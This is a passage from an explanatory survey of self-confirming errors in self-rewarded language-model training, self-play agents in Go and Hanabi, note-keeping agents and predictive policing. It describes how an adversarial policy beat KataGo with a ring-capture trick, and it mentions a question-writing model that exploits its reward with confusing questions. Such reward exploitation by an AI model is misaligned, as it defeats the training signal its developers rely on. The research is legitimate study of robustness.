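A model with a consistent misconception starts out with an error that many of its answers share. Suppose it answers that a price which rises 20 percent and then falls 20 percent returns to its original level, when the price actually ends up 4 percent lower. If the model makes this mistake 70 percent of the time, the wrong answer will win about 99 percent of votes held among 32 answers. The same mistake will win similar votes on questions about salaries, populations and rents, and each win will reward the faulty reasoning behind it.

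Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote reward to fail in such cases, and their formula shows why larger batches would not solve the problem. The model could still become more accurate at maths overall, because its unrelated mistakes would continue to cancel, while growing more certain that the price returns to its original level. Leaving the final answer out of the update would not help, because the mistake is in the reasoning.

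The length rule is the closest test of this prediction, but the researchers imposed that error from outside. A real misconception might affect only one question in a hundred, and training on the others might weaken it, for example by teaching the model to multiply successive changes correctly. He and colleagues found that training on some problems can help with others. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward response was usually wrong. The model still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Whether correct reasoning elsewhere would outweigh a faulty rule probably depends on how often each comes up.

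### Rewarding confidence

A model can also grade a single response by how confident it was while writing it. One such reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from giving every word the same probability. Other rewards use the probability of the whole response or the average uncertainty per word.

He and colleagues compared these rewards and found that they failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short. Ten words with a probability of 90 percent each have a combined probability of 35 percent, while for a hundred such words it is about 0.003 percent. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Rewarding self-certainty led to a slower decline, as did majority voting. But Rahman and colleagues found that training on self-certainty eventually collapsed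 in every setting they tried, including with a maths-specialised model that remained stable under majority voting.

To see how such training affects answers to individual problems, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for low uncertainty. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed between right and wrong.

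Confidence rewards can also create shared errors, because they favour confident-sounding responses to every question. After removing the effect of response length, Wilson and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the self-certainty and true-label updates was 0.94 to 0.97 in the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 in the two Llama models.

Zhang and colleagues instead reward a response if its intermediate steps consistently make its own final answer more likely than the alternatives. This should penalise a response that calculates 68.4 and then answers 0, at least at first. But a response that consistently applies a misconception could still score well, since each step would lead to the same wrong conclusion.

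### Stopping early and checking from outside

The simplest way to avoid collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems with correct answers, and measured the model's accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this sample as on the other test sets, so the sample was enough to choose a good stopping point.

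These labels show when average accuracy starts to fall, but they don't correct the model's individual mistakes. A misconception that affects one problem in a hundred would appear in only about two of the 174, so average accuracy could keep rising while the misconception grew stronger.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried labelling every question in advance with the original model's majority answers. Training became more stable and reached similar accuracy. This makes sense because the labels no longer change with the model, so always answering "1" does not earn the maximum reward. But fixed labels can hold back learning. In Wilson and colleagues' run, labels from the original model supplied only 63 percent of the useful part of the true-label update at step 20, compared with 98 percent for fresh votes.

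Another remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented collapse for at least three passes through the data, even when the researchers used agreement among the model's answers to decide which problems were easy. The self-assigned reward soon settled near 0.9, so further agreement could raise it only slightly.

An outside check can correct a wrong vote as well as limit the damage from it. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the answer that wins the model's vote earns a reward only if its proof passes Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This check would expose the mistake about the 20 percent changes, but it works only for questions that someone can translate accurately into formal mathematics.

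## Experiments on agents trained by self-play

In Go or chess, an agent can train without grading its own answers, because the rules determine who won each game. The usual method is self-play, in which the agent or copies of it supply the opponents, partners or tasks. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker. But they learn only from the games that they and their copies play, so they can be wrong about positions that never come up in those games.

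### What practice against a copy covers

A Go program trained by self-play uses a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. The program plays against itself, then adjusts the network to match the result. Its estimate for a position improves only if games reach similar positions, and the program's own moves determine which positions they reach.

Suppose the network gives a large group of stones a 99 percent chance of surviving, when a patient opponent could always capture it. The opponent is a copy of the same network, so it gives the attack a 1 percent chance of succeeding and plays elsewhere. The group survives as predicted, and the two copies are in a self-confirming equilibrium. The same mistake makes the defender too optimistic and the attacker too pessimistic, but only the attacker can expose it, by attacking. Programs add some randomness to their moves, but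 if the attack takes 20 moves and each has a 5 percent chance of being played, the whole sequence will occur by chance about once in 10^26 tries.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. An agent might learn rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the last one. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock again. Each new version wins every game against the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first.

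Training against the whole record of past versions avoids this. After one round of rock and one of paper, the best reply to the record is paper again, which wins half the time and draws the other half. Once paper makes up more than two-thirds of the record, scissors becomes the best reply. The best reply changes less and less often, and the record approaches one-third of each move, a mix that breaks even on average against any opponent.

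In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If such a game has finitely many strategies and each new version of the agent is a best response to the average of all earlier ones, that average approaches a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit a player who follows it. But the guarantee requires finding the best response among all possible strategies, and it holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so no Go program comes close to meeting these conditions. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) finds that self-play can also do well against new opponents in games with more than two players, if the game is close to a set of separate two-player contests.

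### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker to beat it, using about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training had used.

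The attacker gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. (A visit is one step of the program's search through possible continuations.) At 10 million visits per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

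KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring of stones.

The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

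*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such rings rarely occur in human games, but a player can reliably create one on purpose. These programs can also misplay unfamiliar shapes when no one is trying to exploit them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a classical Go problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120, whose strange shapes caused KataGo and earlier programs to miss many of the key moves.

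### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that one in 1,250 self-play games started from a position where the trick was already under way. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

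*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further repairs. The first was a nine-round arms race in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won with ring captures.

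| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network, with the latest attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

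The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table cannot be used to rank the repairs. More search helped the defenders. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 percent to 27 percent at 65,536 visits. Another new attacker beat the arms-race defender in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

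Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that did not use a ring and beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits. The attacker led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented KataGo from recapturing.

The transformer learned only from its own self-play games and still failed, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may discourage exploration. If so, KataGo's original error would be a self-confirming belief.

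KataGo has now trained on many ring positions, however, and it defends well against the rings it has seen but still misjudges new ones, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation. Human players see only slight differences between these rings and handle all of them easily. KataGo seems to have learned a way of judging groups that works in ordinary games, then a set of corrections for particular rings, without learning the general idea of a ring. A belief of this kind can survive after the agent starts to see evidence against it.

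The problem may still be there. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He did not report a test. A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as 凤凰网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so his win is not evidence about rings.

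### Private conventions in cooperative games

When players share a goal, training with a copy causes a different problem. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, they both get its points. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine better levers, say the third, and scores 1 every time. A separately trained agent may have settled on the seventh, and together the two score 0. Two such agents match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both picked the only lever that stands out.

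Each agent's choice is the best response to its copy's, so both pairs are in a Nash equilibrium. Pairing players from different equilibria can ruin the result in a cooperative game, but in a two-player zero-sum game neither player does worse.

Hu and colleagues studied this at a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints. Each hint points out a partner's cards of one colour or number. An experienced pair can give a hint an extra meaning, such as "play your newest card".

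Their remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable. In Hanabi these are the colours, so an agent's "blue" may be its partner's "red", and the pair cannot rely on a secret meaning for blue. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their expected score and φ is a random relabelling, the agent maximises

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))].

In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so choosing one of them scores 1/9 on average. The tenth lever stays where it is and scores 0.9, so the agent learns to choose it.

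For each training method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with different random starts and network designs, then paired them up. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training | Score with a copy | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
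| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

When agents play with copies of themselves, all four methods look equally good. In one pair of ordinary self-play agents, a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. Other-play removed private codes that depend on a particular colour, but not every private code. One agent trained with other-play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which means the same thing when the colours are swapped.

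Twenty people from a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The test was small, but the gap was large: they averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two.

According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a regularity that sustains itself and settles a choice between alternatives. Driving on the left is an example. Suppose a Hanabi agent expects its partner to discard after a certain hint. If the partner is a copy, it does discard, because both agents learned to act on that expectation. The expectation is therefore a self-fulfilling prediction that is true among copies.

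The same expectation is usually false when the agent plays with a stranger. Whether the agent already held a false belief during training depends on how general that belief was. The belief "my training partner will discard" was true throughout training, but "players discard after this hint" was false even then, and self-play could never have exposed the error because the agent met no other players. An agent trained only with copies of itself has no reason to learn the difference between these two beliefs.

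Designers can also give every agent the same conventions before training. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) asks coding agents to write Hanabi programs for unfamiliar partners that follow a published set of human conventions. It also warns the agents that the program with the highest self-play score may not be the best one to submit.

### Language models that set their own problems

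Language models can train by self-play, setting problems and then solving them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model does both jobs with no outside problems or answers. It proposes a task by writing a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that training rewards the model for both good tasks and correct solutions.

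The interpreter is an outside check. It would expose the misconception that a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent fall cancel out, because a program that multiplies 100 by 1.2 and then by 0.8 returns 96. If a program always gives the same output, the recorded answer is correct by construction throughout training.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no such check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes maths questions. Another, the Solver, answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the training label. SeRL, from the same year, starts with a small set of human-written problems but also uses the model's most common answers to label the new problems it generates.

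The Challenger earns the most when the Solver's answers are about evenly split. Such questions are at the right level to learn from, but votes on them are the least reliable. Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct labels fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third, which means that more than a third of the answers that training treated as correct in the third round were wrong. The questions had become harder, and the Solver's scores on standard maths tests rose over the same rounds, so the fall does not mean that the Solver was getting worse.

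A Challenger can also split the Solver's votes by writing confusing questions. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem generator that exploits its reward. It also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on code raised accuracy and then destroyed it, though stopping early recovered part of the loss.

Many newer systems use some outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents R-Few, a version of R-Zero that gives the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the training data. It also describes SPICE, which bases its questions and answers on documents from a large collection. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine, so search results can supply facts that neither the question writer nor the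 solver had learned. Errors in the documents or search results can still make the answers wrong.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that its system, EasyRL, became more accurate at labelling questions over three rounds, even as it selected harder ones. EasyRL learns from a small amount of labelled data before it labels other questions itself. It takes those questions from an existing set, whereas R-Zero writes its own, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the labelled data.

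Models can also keep improving for several rounds without outside data. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that read images. One model's score on visual maths tests rose from 50.7 to 54.1 percent in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. But higher scores can hide growing confidence in particular mistakes, as they can with majority-vote reward.

*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. But the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that a language-model judge's rewards are limited by the judge's competence.

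### Past versions, varied opponents and outside checks

Keeping past versions in training prevents an agent from forgetting what it has learned. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, the defender's training data included games from every earlier round, and later defenders could still beat the earlier attackers. But past versions use only attacks already found. The final defender beat the first eight attackers but often lost to the ninth.

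Varied opponents can expose new errors, but only if they differ from the agent in relevant ways. All nine attackers in the arms race captured rings, so the defender faced variations of one strategy. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, which limits how many a developer can find. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that maintain a population of strategies, but they did not test these on Go.

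Hu and colleagues trained a population of Hanabi agents together, but the agents still played badly with outside partners. This makes sense, since a population can settle on the third lever just as a pair can. Even success with separately trained agents may not carry over to people. The self-play agent in their human test scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with the board game players. Other-play helped because the researchers had identified a specific way strangers' codes would differ and varied it.

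An agent whose evidence is kept correct by an outside check can still gather too little of it. KataGo's games were all scored correctly under Go's rules, but it still misjudged rings of stones. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a study of language models that reached a compatible conclusion, that stable self-play needs both control over which data enter training and a reward tied to reality, and that it collapses by default if either is missing.

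Agents playing Hanabi also worked together better when they predicted whether their own cards were safe to play. Their scores with unfamiliar partners rose from 2.52 to 17.65, a larger gain than other-play achieved alone. Hu and colleagues think this is because the predictions encouraged agents to act on information about the cards rather than on private codes.

For a model like Absolute Zero's, the interpreter can correct the mistake about percentages only if the model proposes a task in which the mistake can occur. The reward for proposing a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds. If the solver makes the mistake 70 percent of the time, the reward is 0.7, so training encourages more tasks like it and the solver gets practice. If the solver makes the mistake every time, the reward is zero, and training does not encourage the model to propose the task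 again.

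## Experiments on language model agents that keep their own notes

Self-play changes a model's weights, but a language model agent can also learn with fixed weights by keeping notes. Before a task, the agent reads its notes, or a program selects the most relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. The agent then acts, sees what happens and writes down its conclusions. Only the notes carry over to the next session.

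An error can enter this loop when the agent misreads a result or draws too broad a conclusion from one it read correctly, as the train assistant does when it concludes from a few timeouts that "the service is broken". The agent may also garble a good note while rewriting it, or apply it to the wrong task. As in the bandit problem, the hardest errors to correct are those that discourage the agent from taking a useful action.

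Notes also make one kind of experiment easy, since a researcher can delete a sentence and run the agent again.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island. The researchers gave the agents no task and told them only that they were curious and easily bored. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour the researchers reset each island and its agent's session, so only the agent's files carried over. One file was a log of events, which agents could add to without changing existing entries. Another held knowledge and techniques, which they could rewrite. The researchers instructed them to mark which entries they had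 verified and to correct any that turned out to be false.

After 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals and an hour on a fresh island for each goal. They compared the results with those of 13 newcomers that used the same model but had empty files.

| Goal | After 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
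| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar to newcomers | Similar to experienced agents |

The notes mostly helped. On the last goal, however, two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

Agent 7 was one of the weaker builders. It had written, wrongly, that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them and that it should throw them into position instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this claim from its files, then ran the original and edited versions five times each on all four goals. The edited version built significantly taller towers.

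The deletion test changes only the passages about one claim and keeps the model, the goal, the island and the rest of the notes the same. Comparing agent 7 with newcomers could not have shown that this note was the cause, because their files differed in many other ways. Repeated runs show how much the scores vary by chance. With five runs on each side, the researchers' statistical test counts a difference as significant only if one version scores better in roughly 23 of the 25 possible pairings of runs. They made 12 comparisons, across three agents and four goals, so one significant difference by chance would not be surprising. They found four, all on goals where the deleted text was relevant.

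This is good evidence that the note lowered agent 7's scores, but not evidence of how often agents write such notes, because the researchers chose the agent and the belief to test, and all the runs started from one agent's history.

They also deleted true notes. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Without that note, its average fell from six towers to two, which is the most that 12 cubes allow. Agent 1 had found that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but it got more objects onto it in total, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them. So even a true note can keep an agent from using a better method.

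### False notes and missing notes

Agent 12 was the only one of the 13 that never recorded how to get onto a platform by jumping and moving at the same time. It never stood on one, either during its 30 hours or in the tests. It spent most of its time arranging cubes on the ground into pictures, including a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat.

If agent 12's only problem had been a missing note, it would have known as much about climbing as a newcomer and could have discovered the technique as other agents did. One newcomer made a similar discovery during its test. It built two towers, said this was the maximum possible with 12 blocks, and kept exploring. After moving the rock, it noticed an extra cube. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and went on to build at least five towers.

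But agent 12 had also marked as "verified" a false note that a jump lifted it only about 0.02 metres and was "useless for climbing real obstacles". Another agent measured a jump of more than 6 metres, so agent 12 may have checked its height at the wrong moment. After writing this note, agent 12 added that climbing was a dead end and that it should not waste time trying, so this looks like a self-confirming belief.

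The researchers did not run a deletion test on agent 12, so the note may not be what kept it on the ground. The agent may have just preferred making pictures. Deleting the note would also have removed the technique, which the agent would then have had to discover.

### What leads an agent to retest a note

Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. Its goal of reaching the Spire gave it a reason to doubt this note, and in its second hour it tried placing the rock from a greater height. This worked, and the agent used the rock as a step to get to the top.

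Agent 10 made the opposite kind of mistake. It wrote a program to juggle two blocks and wrongly recorded ten perfect rounds. It then tried 50 rounds, which took 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent realised that it had been grabbing the blocks back just after letting go. It corrected its notes, added a delay and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. Because the false note was optimistic, the agent kept using the method and found the evidence against it.

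Agent 1 checked its notes even when it didn't need them for anything. While watching the island, it noticed that the simulation was running at about 62 steps per second, not the 600 it had written down. It then remeasured several other "verified" figures and corrected the jump height in its notes.

All these agents had the same model and instructions, so whether an agent tested a false note again seems to have depended largely on what it happened to be doing. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their discoveries and beliefs, since different agents had different false beliefs. Sharing the results behind the beliefs, as Park and Puranam's simulated managers did, would probably be safer, because otherwise a note that Agent 12 had marked "verified" would look as trustworthy as any other agent's.

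### Lessons that endorse a mistake

Many systems have an agent reflect on each task and store a lesson from it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies it. An accurate record of a failure would not count as a trap. In the paper's example, the rules forbid using travel certificates to pay for changes to a reservation. An agent tries to do so, and the payment fails. It decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

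Despite the name, such a lesson need not be a self-confirming belief, because each time the agent follows it, the payment fails again, which is evidence against the lesson. The problem is closer to self-generated evidence, because the agent judges its own conduct and later treats that judgement as information about how the world works.

Zhu and colleagues compared lessons from four methods on simulated retail customer-service tasks, each with at least one failed attempt. Three annotators read each lesson alongside the task's rules and the records of the attempts, without knowing which method had produced it. They decided by majority vote whether the lesson was a trap.

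| How the system wrote lessons | Lessons that endorsed an error |
|---|---|
| One model makes one attempt and reflects on it | 22% |
| One model makes one attempt, judges whether it succeeded, then writes lessons | 16% |
| One model makes four attempts and compares them | 11% |
| Two models make two attempts each, a third drafts lessons, and the first two must both approve them | 5% |

Using different models does not explain all of the fall from 22 to 5 percent, because comparing several attempts by one model already halved the rate. These rates do not apply to customer service in general because of how the tasks were chosen. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons the annotators read or how often they agreed, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

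A separate comparison isolates the review step. Out of every 100 drafted lessons, 80 were correct. One reviewer alone would have kept 72 of the correct lessons and 8 of the wrong ones. Requiring both reviewers to approve kept about 66 correct lessons and 2 wrong ones, so about 14 correct lessons were lost in all. The second reviewer removed about as many correct lessons as wrong ones. Adding the second reviewer is worthwhile only if keeping a wrong lesson does more harm than losing a correct one.

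The two reviewers seem to have made largely separate mistakes. One approved 40 percent of the wrong lessons and the other 32 percent. If their mistakes had been independent, about 13 percent of the wrong lessons would have passed both reviews, and 12 percent did. A misconception that both models shared would pass both reviews much more often. The reviewers also worked only from existing records and did not try any of the lessons.

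To test whether bad lessons affect behaviour, Zhu and colleagues picked new tasks for which the system had retrieved a confirmed trap, and ran the agent 60 times in each of three conditions. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50 percent of runs and completed the task in 40 percent. With the lesson deleted, these figures were 30 and 55 percent, and with the lesson corrected, they were 20 and 65 percent. The model was evidently prone to this error even without the lesson, which may be why correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it.

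Lessons from plain self-reflection barely helped agents on new tasks across three areas of customer service. Agents that used them succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for agents without notes and 85.1 percent for agents that used lessons from the full method.

### Keeping rival explanations

An agent might avoid some of these errors if it did not have to settle on one explanation. Liao and colleagues designed their Belief Memory system to store several possible answers to a question, such as why a service is timing out, each with its own probability. When a new observation supports an answer with strength Δ, the probability p of that answer rises to

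1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. If the observation supports a rival answer instead, p falls to 0.25.

Suppose the train assistant gives "the service is dead" a probability of 0.7, then sees three more timeouts, each with a strength of 0.5. The probability rises to 0.85, then 0.93, then 0.96. One successful request would cut it to 0.25. The formula treats each timeout as independent evidence, so a single overload that causes several timeouts can still make the assistant nearly certain. The probabilities are only rough scores, since a language model estimates Δ and the scores for rival answers need not add up to 1.

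The assistant's notes list "temporarily overloaded" alongside "dead", which may lead it to retry the service. But the update rule doesn't require a retry, and the score for "dead" stays at 0.96 until one happens. The system gradually gives less priority to entries it hasn't updated recently, so the assistant might also retry the service because the note is no longer in its prompt.

Liao and colleagues' two main benchmarks do not test whether an agent tries a service again after giving up on it. LoCoMo consists of questions about long conversations that have already finished, so the agent's behaviour cannot affect the evidence. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation, but the researchers built its memory beforehand from expert demonstrations and added nothing from the test runs. The agent completed 60 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 54 percent for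 the best competing system and 29 percent for a version that kept only the most likely answer. This suggests that storing alternatives helps an agent use ambiguous records.

A third test comes closer. Liao and colleagues found 102 entries in the ALFWorld memory that contradicted the best action and ranked high enough to keep the right answer out of the retrieved notes. They then updated each entry ten times with a random mixture of helpful and misleading observations. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many entries as a memory that stored one answer at a time. However, the researchers supplied these observations. An agent that avoids a service would get new ones only by using it again. A direct test would give an agent a service with a temporary fault, let the agent write its own notes, and count how often it tries the service after the fault has gone.

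### Damage from rewriting

An agent can write bad notes even when all its evidence is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth pass, it could solve only 53 percent of the puzzles using those notes. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of updates.

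They repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles, each of which the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without notes. Average accuracy fell from 58.5 percent without notes to 38.5 percent after ten passes. In a longer experiment, they restricted what the model could see or change during each update.

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
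| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but these results don't clearly support this. Letting the model add notes but not rewrite them gained only 7 points, and hiding the old notes as well gained another 20. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the model reading its earlier conclusions while it draws new ones. It is then using its own output as evidence, as when a model trains on its predecessor's text. Even the best note-writing method did worse than keeping the original records, so some information was lost when the model first summarised them.

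Notes can also turn a harmless habit into a rule that an agent follows when it shouldn't. Clicking "Next" is sensible while looking for a product, but on a simulated shopping site, one stored routine led an agent to keep doing so when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate. In a series of 15 science tasks, a single set of notes covering all the tasks so far accumulated overgeneralised entries, as judged by a language model, about five times as fast as notes written separately for each task.

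The same problem appeared when the researchers gave four more capable coding agents full control over their notes. All four improved at first and then declined. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 solved 68 percent of puzzles, compared with 78 percent without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 had fallen from a peak of 58 percent to 48 percent, still above the 40 percent it solved without notes.

The island agents also rewrote their notes for 30 hours, yet most ended up doing better than newcomers, perhaps because they kept a permanent log of events and could check a doubtful note against the island. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents that could keep original records generally did better than agents that had to condense everything.

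### Errors that outlast the note

Deleting a bad note may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction, in which a stored rule affects what an agent does, the agent saves a record of what it did, and it later derives a new rule from that record. Suppose someone deletes the train assistant's note that the service is broken. The assistant's records still contain weeks of sessions in which it got train times elsewhere. It could conclude from these records that the other source is the right one to use, and keep avoiding the service.

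For a single round of rule-writing, let q be the chance that the agent works from records made under a bad rule, α the chance that it then writes another bad rule, and η the chance that the system stores that new rule. The chance that all three happen is

q × α × η.

With values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, this is 9 percent. Deleting the old rule leaves the records made under it unchanged. A designer could exclude those records to reduce q, or review new rules before storing them to reduce η.

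Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this process, but they do not claim to have shown that one caused the other. They label a rule bad if it is associated with later failures, so a difficult group of tasks could produce both the failures and a series of rules labeled bad.

They also tested a system that writes guidance for the current task, then discards it and keeps only records of the agent's actions and their outcomes. This worked better than storing the guidance in all four settings. On ALFWorld, Llama 4 Scout's success rate was 55 percent with discarded guidance and 27 percent with stored guidance. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96 and 93 percent. This is evidence that stored guidance can do harm, but an agent that only reused a bad rule would produce the same pattern, so the comparison does not isolate error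 reproduction.

Original records are also limited, because they cover only what the agent did. If the train assistant only rereads its log of timeouts, it cannot learn that the service has recovered.

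## Observations of prediction systems in use

A police department's crime records have the same gap as the train assistant's log. They contain what residents reported and what officers found, so an unreported offence is recorded only if an officer is there to see it. Software that uses these records to decide where officers go therefore influences its own future data. Video platforms, banks and hospitals use prediction systems with similar loops. The evidence about them ranges from large randomised experiments to arguments without data.

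### Predictive policing

PredPol, one of the best-known crime-prediction systems, divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and flags the riskiest ones for each shift. It adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in square r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where μ_r is the square's background rate and the sum runs over the times t_i of past recorded crimes there. θ sets how much each crime adds to the prediction, and ω sets how quickly its effect fades. Nothing in the formula represents how many officers were around to record those crimes.

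In a simulation, Lum and Isaac (2016, *To predict and serve?*) ran this algorithm on real drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar estimated drug use.

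The algorithm produced that result by reproducing a pattern in old records, which does not require a feedback loop. To create a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent more recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent officers. Its forecasts then became more and more concentrated on those places. The 20 percent increase was an assumption, however. PredPol also says in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively.

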